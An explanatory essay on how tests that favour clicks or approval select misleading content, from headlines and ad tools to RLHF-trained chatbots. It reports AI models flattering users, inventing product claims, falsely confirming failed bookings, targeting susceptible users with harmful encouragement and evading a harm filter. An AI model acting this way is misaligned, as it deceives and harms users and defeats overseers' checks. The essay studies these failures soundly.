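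"No significant harm" can also mean that the test was too small to detect any. Suppose a guardrail blocks a change only if it reduces visits by 1 percent or more, and a company adopts 20 changes that each reduce them by 0.3 percent. Every change passes, but visits fall by about 6 percent. A long-run holdout could catch this because it compares the old product with one that has all 20 changes. Running each test longer may not help much. For several of Bing's key measures, Kohavi and colleagues found that longer experiments did not estimate the percentage effect more precisely.

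Companies can also use users' survey answers directly in ranking. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms were already using survey questions about individual posts or videos. One reported that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Even a correlation this weak helps when a platform chooses from many posts. If it picks the best of 25 by predicted answer, users will on average rate that post 0.2 × 1.97 = 0.39 standard deviations above the average post. The same arithmetic makes headlines drift toward exaggeration, but here it works in the reader's favor. Ranking by survey answers still rewards pleasant falsehoods if readers believe them.

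### Removing variants before the test

Checking headlines before a test can keep misleading ones from winning it. If one headline in 20 is misleading, about 19 percent of four-headline batches will contain at least one. If a reporter who covered the meeting checked every headline first and caught 80 percent of the misleading ones, that share would fall to about 4 percent. She would only have to recognize a headline that misstates the vote, not guess what readers will click on.

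The FTC's rule on ticket prices now prohibits sellers from hiding fees, even if their tests show that hidden fees sell more tickets. The rule also binds StubHub's competitors, whose hidden fees had put pressure on StubHub to hide its own. StubHub's staff expected compliance to reduce sales, which suggests that the rule took away a real advantage.

Such rules leave the incentive in place for everything they don't cover. A ticket site that must show the full price can still test false claims about how many seats are left, and a newspaper that bans false headlines can still test headlines that are true but misleading.

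### Measuring what people understand

In a 2022 report on dark patterns, FTC staff advised companies that run A/B tests to look at how a design affects customers' understanding of the important terms as well as its effect on sales and clicks. The staff wrote that a company should fix a design if it learns that the design works by giving people false beliefs.

Misunderstandings that matter are often common enough to show up in a small sample. The gym could show its "Join for $5" page to one group of people and a page giving the monthly price to another, then ask both what they would pay in the second month. If 30 percent get it wrong on the first page and 12 percent on the second, testing about 80 people per page would give the gym an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The newspaper's click test needed about 53,000 showings per headline because clicks are rare and the improvement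 was small.

The closest evidence that it would work is Serra-Garcia's experiment, in which freelancers paid for readers' understanding informed readers better than those paid for clicks. However, a team judged on one question will make sure people can answer that question. The gym's page, for example, might state the monthly price in large type but leave the 12-month minimum in the small print. Changing the questions from time to time and having someone outside the design team write them would make this harder.

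### What do companies do now?

Most companies still base decisions on short tests and try to predict the long-term effects. Participants in the 2026 workshop generally preferred to use the short-term value of the metric they cared about, such as using this week's daily visits to estimate daily visits in six months. More elaborate predictions were hard to explain to colleagues and seldom much better. At least seven platforms also run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, and the paper concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

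The participants thought that cases like Bing's were unusual and get too much attention because they make good stories. An analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of them. Microsoft looked for a test in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction and couldn't find one.

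This is good evidence that most short tests aren't badly wrong about the company's own goals, but it is less reassuring about misleading content. Two months is too short to catch the reversal in Facebook's notification test, or any that takes two years. The workshop's list of areas where reversals are more common includes changes to signals of content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. Companies have most often misled people in two of those three areas. An effect can also grow without changing direction. In an experiment at Pandora, the music service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

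Average activity per remaining user can hide the loss of people who leave. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) warn that a change can look good at first and neutral later while still reducing value for the company. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 users stay with the old version and 900 with the new one, and those who stay are equally active. Activity per remaining user is the same, but total activity is about 5 percent lower with the new version. The researchers, who work with Huawei, propose starting several groups of users at different times within one short test, then estimating both the final effect and the value lost before it is reached.

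### Why do companies keep harmful winners?

Greg Linden, a former Amazon employee who blogs as glinden (2012), recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' happiness and the company's revenue. The tests had measured the gain within days, but anyone who objected had to produce equally convincing figures for a loss that hadn't fully happened yet.

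Deadlines make this worse. Cunningham and colleagues write that teams usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, and typically have performance goals covering 6 to 12 months. A manager who had removed Facebook's clickbait penalty could have met her targets and changed jobs before the loss appeared. The loss would also have been hard to trace to her decision, since Facebook had made thousands of others in the meantime.

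Even a manager who knows about the harm may not be sure how large it is. For example, the FTC says Amazon lost sign-ups when it tried clearer Prime screens, and a manager who sees such a drop may be tempted to count all of it as a loss.

In the cases where Bing, Google and YouTube changed course, the harm to users eventually hurt the company too, because annoyed users searched less, ignored ads or left. Long-run tests are good at detecting this kind of harm, but they may detect nothing when the harm falls on people outside the company. StubHub's customers were no more likely to leave after buying with hidden fees. When a pill seller on Facebook cheats a woman with bad knees, she loses her money and an honest clinic loses a patient, but she may keep using Facebook as much as before.

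## What changes when AI writes the variants?

People wrote nearly all of the headlines, ads and screens described so far. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write 25 headlines in seconds, as many as Upworthy's staff had to write for each story. Some of the model's headlines may be false even though nobody intended that, and perhaps nobody has read them.

In a generative loop, a language model writes the variants, and a platform shows them to people and keeps whichever does best. The results may also change what the model writes next.

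### What do the results change?

Suppose the Elm Street newspaper uses a language model to write its headlines. In the simplest design, selection only, the model writes ten headlines for the pool story and the test picks one. The winners may be more misleading than the drafts, but the drafts don't get worse from story to story because the test results aren't fed back to the model.

The newspaper could instead put past winners in the prompt, the instructions it gives the model, and ask for more in the same style. The model then imitates winners much as human writers do, so overstatement can build up from one story to the next. An editor can still read the examples and remove any that misled people.

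Test results affect the most headlines when the newspaper trains the model on clicks. Training adjusts the billions of internal numbers that determine what the model writes, so it affects every later headline, including those the newspaper never tests. An editor can't tell from these numbers whether the model has learned to use strong verbs or to raise false alarms. If a software company trains one model for hundreds of newspapers, they all get whatever habit the model learns.

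AI makes it easy to write more headlines, but testing them still requires many readers. If the newspaper has 20,000 visitors and tests 100 headlines, each headline is shown 200 times and gets about six clicks, so luck largely decides the winner. If true click-through rates vary as little as in the earlier examples, testing 100 headlines would favor misleading headlines about a quarter less strongly than testing four. A company can get around this limit by training software to predict clicks and using it to score thousands of drafts that no reader has seen.

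### Meta's ad writer

Meta has built such a system for advertisers. Its Text Generation tool, launched in November 2023, suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit them, ignore them, or run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system then favors those that perform best. Meta trained the tool's first model to imitate curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta later trained a model called AdLlama on clicks.

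The researchers began with ads for which advertisers had written several texts by hand, with the same picture and target audience. From these they made about 7 million pairs and marked which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate. They then trained a second program, a reward model, to predict the winner. It was right on about 57 percent of new pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Noise probably explains part of the difficulty, since two equally good ads shown 2,000 times each, the minimum for inclusion, can easily differ by half a percentage point in click-through rate.

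AdLlama then practiced writing ads, and the training made texts that scored well more likely. It maximized

reward model's score − β × (change from the starting model) − α × length

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

When training went on too long, the scores kept rising but the text became irrelevant or repetitive, as Goodhart's law would predict. The researchers therefore chose a version of the model using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings. These checks can catch gibberish, but a fluent exaggeration could pass both, because the second reward model also judged text by its likely clicks and the human raters gave preferences without checking facts.

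From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was about 3.3 percent for those with AdLlama and 3.1 percent for the others, a relative increase of 6.7 percent, though the true increase could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations but not more ads, which suggests that they liked its suggestions better.

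The researchers analyzed clicks, how often ads were shown, and the number of ads and variations, but not whether the ads were accurate. When they discuss limitations, they mention creativity and following the advertiser's preferred tone, but not truth. The extra clicks could have come from clearer writing or from bigger promises.

Advertisers have to approve each text before it runs, and they know their products. If the physiotherapy clinic enters "Exercises that can ease knee pain" and the software suggests "Say goodbye to knee pain", the owner can reject it, which the pill seller would have no reason to do. But the owner may take it for ordinary advertising language or assume that Meta has checked it. If it then wins the test because patients expect a cure, this is unnoticed selection.

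AdLlama was trained on a single batch of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would let any tendency to exaggerate build up.

Meta and Google now offer advertisers tools that write ad text and choose which version to show. Meta's software offered to do both for Jeff Horwitz's test ads. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that businesses would eventually need to supply little more than a goal and a way to pay. In a fully automated campaign, the advertiser might never read the winning ad, so nobody who knows the product would have checked it.

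### Google's AI headlines

In late 2025 Google began testing AI-written headlines in Discover, a personalized feed of articles on phones. It later tried them in ordinary search results too. Some of them misdescribed the articles:

| What the article reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
| The Steam Machine, a gaming computer, probably won't be priced like a console | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
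| A faster type of wireless charger, Qi2 25W, usually makes little difference | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" |
| A critical look at an AI tool for cheating | "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" |

The first article didn't reveal a price. 9to5Google, which published the second, called Google's version "simply false". The third example, from Tech Times' *Google Expands AI-Generated Headlines From Discover to Search* (2026), isn't false but leaves out the criticism. The Decoder pointed out that clickbait is against Google's own rules for Discover.

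Google at first called its AI-written headlines a small experiment, but in January 2026 it made them a permanent feature of Discover, saying they performed well for "user satisfaction". According to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026), the software writes them for "trending topics" that several outlets have covered. Each headline appears with a picture from one of the outlets and looks much like a normal news item, so readers may blame that outlet for Google's mistake. A notice that AI can make mistakes appears only when readers tap "See more".

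Combining stories also causes errors. Press Gazette's *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* describes a single summary that covered articles from 14 publishers about Jennifer Lopez at a concert. Some articles were about her outfit and others about her relationship with her daughter, so the summary didn't fit them all.

User satisfaction and surveys are both poor guardrails here because readers who believe a false headline may be satisfied with it.

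Columbia Journalism Review reports another plainly incorrect headline, "US reverses foreign drone ban". Selection by users may have had little to do with these errors. A model that shortens an article to four words can easily drop a "don't", even if nobody tests the result. But Google did test the feature as a whole and kept it after journalists published examples of the errors. Google probably didn't know any particular headline was false when it appeared, but it knowingly kept a process that produces some false ones. Google told reporters it had no plans to roll out the version in search results.

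Google may soon write more than headlines for its Discover feed. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is advertising jobs on teams that generate and recommend AI content for the feed.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the most direct experiment on whether training a model for popularity makes it more deceptive. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

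For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. A third model, gpt-4o-mini, simulated 20 audience members, who each chose a favorite. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. Another, text feedback, also taught it to predict what audience members thought of both versions. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the facts.

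The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, while a larger model, gpt-4o, looked for problems in what they wrote. According to the abstract,

- a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing,
- a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric, and
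- a 7.5 percent boost in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behavior.

The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. Here are some of the results for individual models:

| Task | Model and training | Contests won against the original | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
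| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

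The "6.3 percent increase in sales" means that one trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests instead of 50 percent. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing comes from a model trained with the other method.

The percentage increases also sound large because the problems were rare. A 14 percent rise in misrepresentation means about 27 pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is hard to explain by chance, but the number for Llama fell from about 80 to 57.

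Problems became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, problems rose in 13 of the 20. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose in every case, but disinformation in elections was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

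Deception can't account for most of the trained models' success. With text feedback, Llama misrepresented products in about 0.3 percent more of its pitches. Even if every one of those pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would explain less than 0.2 of the 5.9 percentage points it gained. The model must have won mainly because the audience liked other things about its writing, and any extra misrepresentation was mostly a side effect.

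### Can simulated shoppers and AI judges be trusted?

The simulated audience members in the main experiment were characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Simulated shoppers can't inspect the case and return it if the claim is false. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might use outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims, which would weaken the effect.

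In a test with people, participants saw pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. The figure in the simulation was close, at 55.9 percent, so the simulated shoppers' preferences seem to have been a reasonable guide to people's. But the participants weren't asked what they believed about the products, and with misrepresentation this rare, only one or two of the 49 pitches would be expected to contain any.

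The AI judges are a weaker part of the study. The disinformation judge checked for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would flag a correct figure the model had added but miss a false claim about who carried out a bombing. The populism judge checked for language such as "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely believe. The misrepresentation judge checked whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, which isn't the same as checking each claim against the product description.

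El and Zou compared each judge with human labels on 20 examples. Four of the judges matched the human labels on 18, and the judge for unsafe encouragement matched them on 16. That is decent agreement, but 20 examples are far too few to confirm a change from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

The study also compares the trained models only with untrained ones. Training a model on its own writing might make it invent more details no matter which versions it learns from. To isolate the effect of the audience's choices, researchers could train another model on versions picked at random and see whether it invents as many details.

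Simulation studies of other competitive tasks have also found deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by language models that haggle over prices. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models that competed for bids deceived by default, at a rate above 84 percent. Telling GPT-5 that deception was allowed made its bids more deceptive but didn't help it win more often.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) distinguishes deception from hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as sources of fabricated claims. The silicone case could be either. If the model invents materials regardless of what the audience prefers, changing the reward for popularity won't stop it.

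### Dark patterns nobody asked for

Language models also produce misleading designs before any user has clicked on anything. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for a fictional shoe shop with ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". All 20 websites contained at least one dark pattern, with an average of five, and some had fake customer reviews.

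ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer in all of these conversations and never warned anyone about the dark patterns. Most participants were happy with their pages, and only four raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications. If a real shop had published these pages, the owner might not have known that the reviews were a problem, or even that they were there.

The sales goal in those requests may have encouraged the dark patterns. *Deception at Scale* tested this by having four language models write 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as search panels, carts and membership forms. Some prompts listed business goals such as maximizing revenue, some listed principles of user-friendly design, and some had neither. Four designers then examined every part by hand.

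At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8 percent of the components. Including business goals in the prompt raised the share by 15.8 percentage points compared with prompts that had no stated goal, while including user-friendly principles lowered it by only 5.8. Deal banners and forms for joining or canceling a membership had the most problems, and order tracking had very few.

These studies define deceptive design broadly. One component showed high product ratings without the number of reviews, which could easily mislead a shopper. Another was a cart with no way to remove items, which obstructs shoppers but doesn't mislead them. The missing option may just be unfinished code.

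Nobody selected these designs by testing them on users, so they are a separate source of unintended deception. Krauß and colleagues suggest that the models copy the websites they learned from, many of which contain dark patterns. Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (2026), makes the same argument and proposes an audit of popular tools for building interfaces with AI. If this is right, an old A/B test can still influence new designs. For example, one company might find that a countdown timer increases sales, others might copy it, and a model trained on their pages might then add one to the site of a small shop that has never run a test.

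The effect of the business goals shows that the prompt matters too. A shop owner who asks for "more sign-ups" may want a clearer form, but the model's training data includes many ways to get sign-ups, and some of them are tricks.

Once the shop starts testing, the two sources combine. At the rate in *Deception at Scale*, about 96 percent of four-variant batches will contain at least one deceptive design, compared with 19 percent in the earlier example. In roughly one batch in ten, all four variants will contain one, so no clean design can win the test, even if users would prefer one.

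### Making AI-written variants accurate

El and Zou's models produced misleading content even though they were instructed to stay faithful to the facts. The wording of the instructions does make a difference, however. In a second experiment, *Deception at Scale* compared several prompts on 216 more components. A prompt based on human values reduced deceptive designs the most, more than prompts about usability or an explicit instruction to avoid such designs.

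A company could also add accuracy to what it trains for. Meta already subtracts a penalty for length, and it could subtract another for claims that the advertiser's own description doesn't support. For the Elm Street headlines, the training score might be

score = predicted click-through rate − penalty for unsupported claims

"Council moves to close Elm Street pool" gets 3.6 percent and the accurate headline gets 3.0, so the penalty must exceed 0.6 percentage points. The software also has to detect that a vote for a study doesn't support the word "close".

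If the checking software misses some false headlines, training can make the problem worse. For example, if it catches invented numbers but misses overstated verbs, the model will learn to avoid numbers and use overstated verbs, and measured accuracy will rise. El and Zou suggest using judges like theirs during training but warn that no set of judges can cover every kind of problem. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* lists other approaches researchers have tried, including rewards designed to reduce deception.

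Checking a model's drafts without retraining it is safer, because the model then can't learn what the checker misses. Google gives website owners similar advice. *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's guidance now tells them to check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand.

Checking every variant by hand takes much longer when AI makes it easy to produce many of them. A reporter who needs ten seconds per headline can check four in 40 seconds, but 100 would take her about 17 minutes. Her newspaper could save time by using software to predict which headlines will do best and having her check only the top few before the test. If she checks only the winner after the test, thousands of readers may see a false headline before she rejects it.

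## What do these cases show about AI trained on approval?

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, while companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on people's opinions of their answers. A company first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF works like AdLlama's training, except that the reward model learns to predict how people rate answers, or which of two answers they prefer.

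A rating, like a click, is a proxy. The company wants correct and useful answers, but it can only record whether someone liked an answer soon after reading it. A parent who asks whether the Elm Street pool is closing may give a thumbs-up to a confident, sympathetic "yes" even if that answer is wrong.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in behavior. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55 percent of the time, and the model flatters people in 10 percent of its answers before training. A standard reward model will score flattery about 0.2 higher, the natural logarithm of 55/45. If the company uses a penalty like AdLlama's for moving away from the starting model, training to completion multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, and the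 model flatters people in about 45 percent of its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences distorts the reward and then the model's behavior.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. It can mislead them, for example by leaving someone believing that a bad business plan is good.

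In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them. In this update, one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As with Facebook's weight on anger, a modest change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher.

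OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Neither check measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

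The A/B test and the complaints may both have been accurate. The users who complained loudest weren't necessarily typical, and a person can enjoy one flattering answer but distrust the model after twenty.

### What did OpenAI know?

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. One version, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

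By OpenAI's own account, its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Releasing HH was knowing retention if the team told the decision-makers it was sycophantic, but closer to unnoticed selection if the decision-makers heard only that its tone seemed odd. Neither account suggests that anyone wanted ChatGPT to mislead people.

The evidence that OpenAI knowingly kept a sycophantic version is stronger for GG, the March release it went back to after HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the HH release that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. But GG was also better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose those improvements.

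The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for crises that lasted weeks or months. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let more volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over problems such as deception even if the A/B results looked good. The sycophancy tests gave it a guardrail metric. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

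However, some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The company had changed its safeguards but still had a strong reason to please users.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. It set a final retirement date of February 13, 2026, when about 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used the model daily, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. One user credited it with talking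 him out of suicide, so flattery doesn't explain all of its appeal.

In June 2026, 42 states demanded records about sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight states sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages users to trust it and can reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The states haven't proved their claims in court. To show intent to deceive, they would need evidence that OpenAI chose the agreeable design because it would mislead people.

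### Do models learn to make wrong answers convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied wrong answers that people can't easily recognize. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and with one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and earned more for correct decisions.

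In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the AI when its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated how the students had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
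|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got little or no better at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8 for the version trained on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers from the model trained on judgments of arguments, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

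These results may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They think these bugs may explain much of the evidence. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the figures in the table are weak evidence.

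### Can a model learn whom to mislead?

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, also helped lead an experiment on feedback from users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on this feedback and began another round.

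In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking software failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to react badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

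The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic, with only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encourage harm with them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows how this raises approval. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of ordinary users but only 20 percent of susceptible users, while encouragement gets one from 90 percent of susceptible users. Giving everyone honest advice gets 78.8 percent approval overall. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises this to 80.2 percent. An A/B test with about 13,000 ratings per version would usually detect the gain and record it as an improvement.

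The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, at up to 75 percent of the data, did little to reduce the harm but made the models score better on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead.

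The model that had learned to target 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy. A company's test that represents ordinary users well may include too few susceptible people to reveal the problem.

No real people took part in the training. The background descriptions also implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers found a similar effect without these clues. Real populations may well include enough susceptible people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite research suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of people could be prone to delusional thinking, but not all of them would reward a chatbot for encouraging it.

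The GPT-4o update came about five months after this study and used the same kind of feedback. It supports the prediction that user approval can reward sycophancy in a real product. OpenAI didn't report whether GPT-4o flattered some users more than others, so the episode doesn't confirm the prediction about targeting.

### How is training different from a product test?

| | Product test | Training on approval |
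|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the variants? | Writers, designers or a language model | The model being trained |
| What does selection change? | Which finished item people see | Parameters that affect all the model's later answers |
| How many rounds are there? | Often one per item, with more if writers copy winners | Many small updates, often repeated for new releases |
| Is the evaluator the person harmed? | Often, though people who don't click can be misled too | Often when users give the ratings, rarely when paid raters do |

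OpenAI couldn't simply delete sycophancy from GG, because the same parameters also produced its better answers in math and coding. A newspaper, by contrast, can withdraw a misleading headline without changing the rest of its site.

Training also doesn't require anyone to notice and copy a winning trick. In the earlier headline example, headlines became more misleading on average only as fast as writers imitated the winners. A training program adjusts the model automatically after each batch of answers, although a penalty for departing from the starting model can limit the change.

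A paid rater who approves a wrong medical answer doesn't take the medicine, so she may never learn of the mistake. A user might learn of it, but usually after giving the thumbs-up. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to an individual rater, as it can to an individual user.

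The April update involved both kinds of selection. OpenAI trained each candidate model partly on approval, then compared the models in an A/B test. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that people liked. If a model has learned in training to win approval by flattery, it will tend to do well in a later test of approval too.

### What the argument establishes

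The argument from product tests to AI training has four steps:

1. A process that keeps whatever people respond to best can select misleading content, even if nobody running it intends to deceive and the software doesn't represent the content as misleading.
2. Training on approval is a process of this kind.
3. For some questions, misleading answers get more approval than accurate ones.
4. Training strengthens the tendency to give such answers, and the tendency carries over to new questions.

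If all four are true, training on approval can produce a model that misleads people without planning to, whether or not one calls that deception.

The company cases support step 1, but they are less clear-cut than the usual summary of the argument, which is that tests have selected misleading content without any deceiver. Meta's delivery system learned to show more scam ads to people who had clicked on them. Nobody had to choose that effect, but scammers wrote the ads. The public evidence about Credit Karma and Amazon begins when staff allegedly already knew that their screens misled people. These cases show that the selecting process doesn't need to aim at deception, but none of them is a well-documented example of deception that nobody intended or knew about at any stage.

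Step 2 follows from how the training works. Steps 3 and 4 need evidence from models, because shoppers' reactions to hidden ticket fees can't show whether raters prefer wrong medical advice. The ChatGPT episode supports both steps for flattery. Williams and colleagues found evidence of both for more serious deception, but only with simulated users, as in "Moloch's Bargain". Wen and colleagues tested whether real people would accept wrong answers, so the doubts about their results are especially important.

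### Could a model still plan to deceive?

Blind selection is enough to produce misleading answers, but they may also be planned. Natural selection is blind, and it produced both orchids that deceive bees without any plan and people who plan their lies. Similarly, a model might acquire a habit of saying that bookings succeeded, or it might work out what the user can see and choose a lie she won't discover. If the answers are the same in both cases, the ratings will be too.

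Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often included a willingness to manipulate her for her own benefit. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

Behavior alone can be just as ambiguous. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model changes its answer after a person challenges it, giving in looks the same from outside as correcting a mistake. The study describes its results as consistent with the idea that RLHF rewards agreement, but it couldn't examine the models' internal workings.

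Researchers could test this by changing what the user can find out. In the booking example, they could tell the model that the airline will immediately text the user if a booking fails. If the false confirmations stopped, that would suggest the model had been taking into account how likely the user was to discover the truth. If they continued, a fixed habit would be a more likely explanation.

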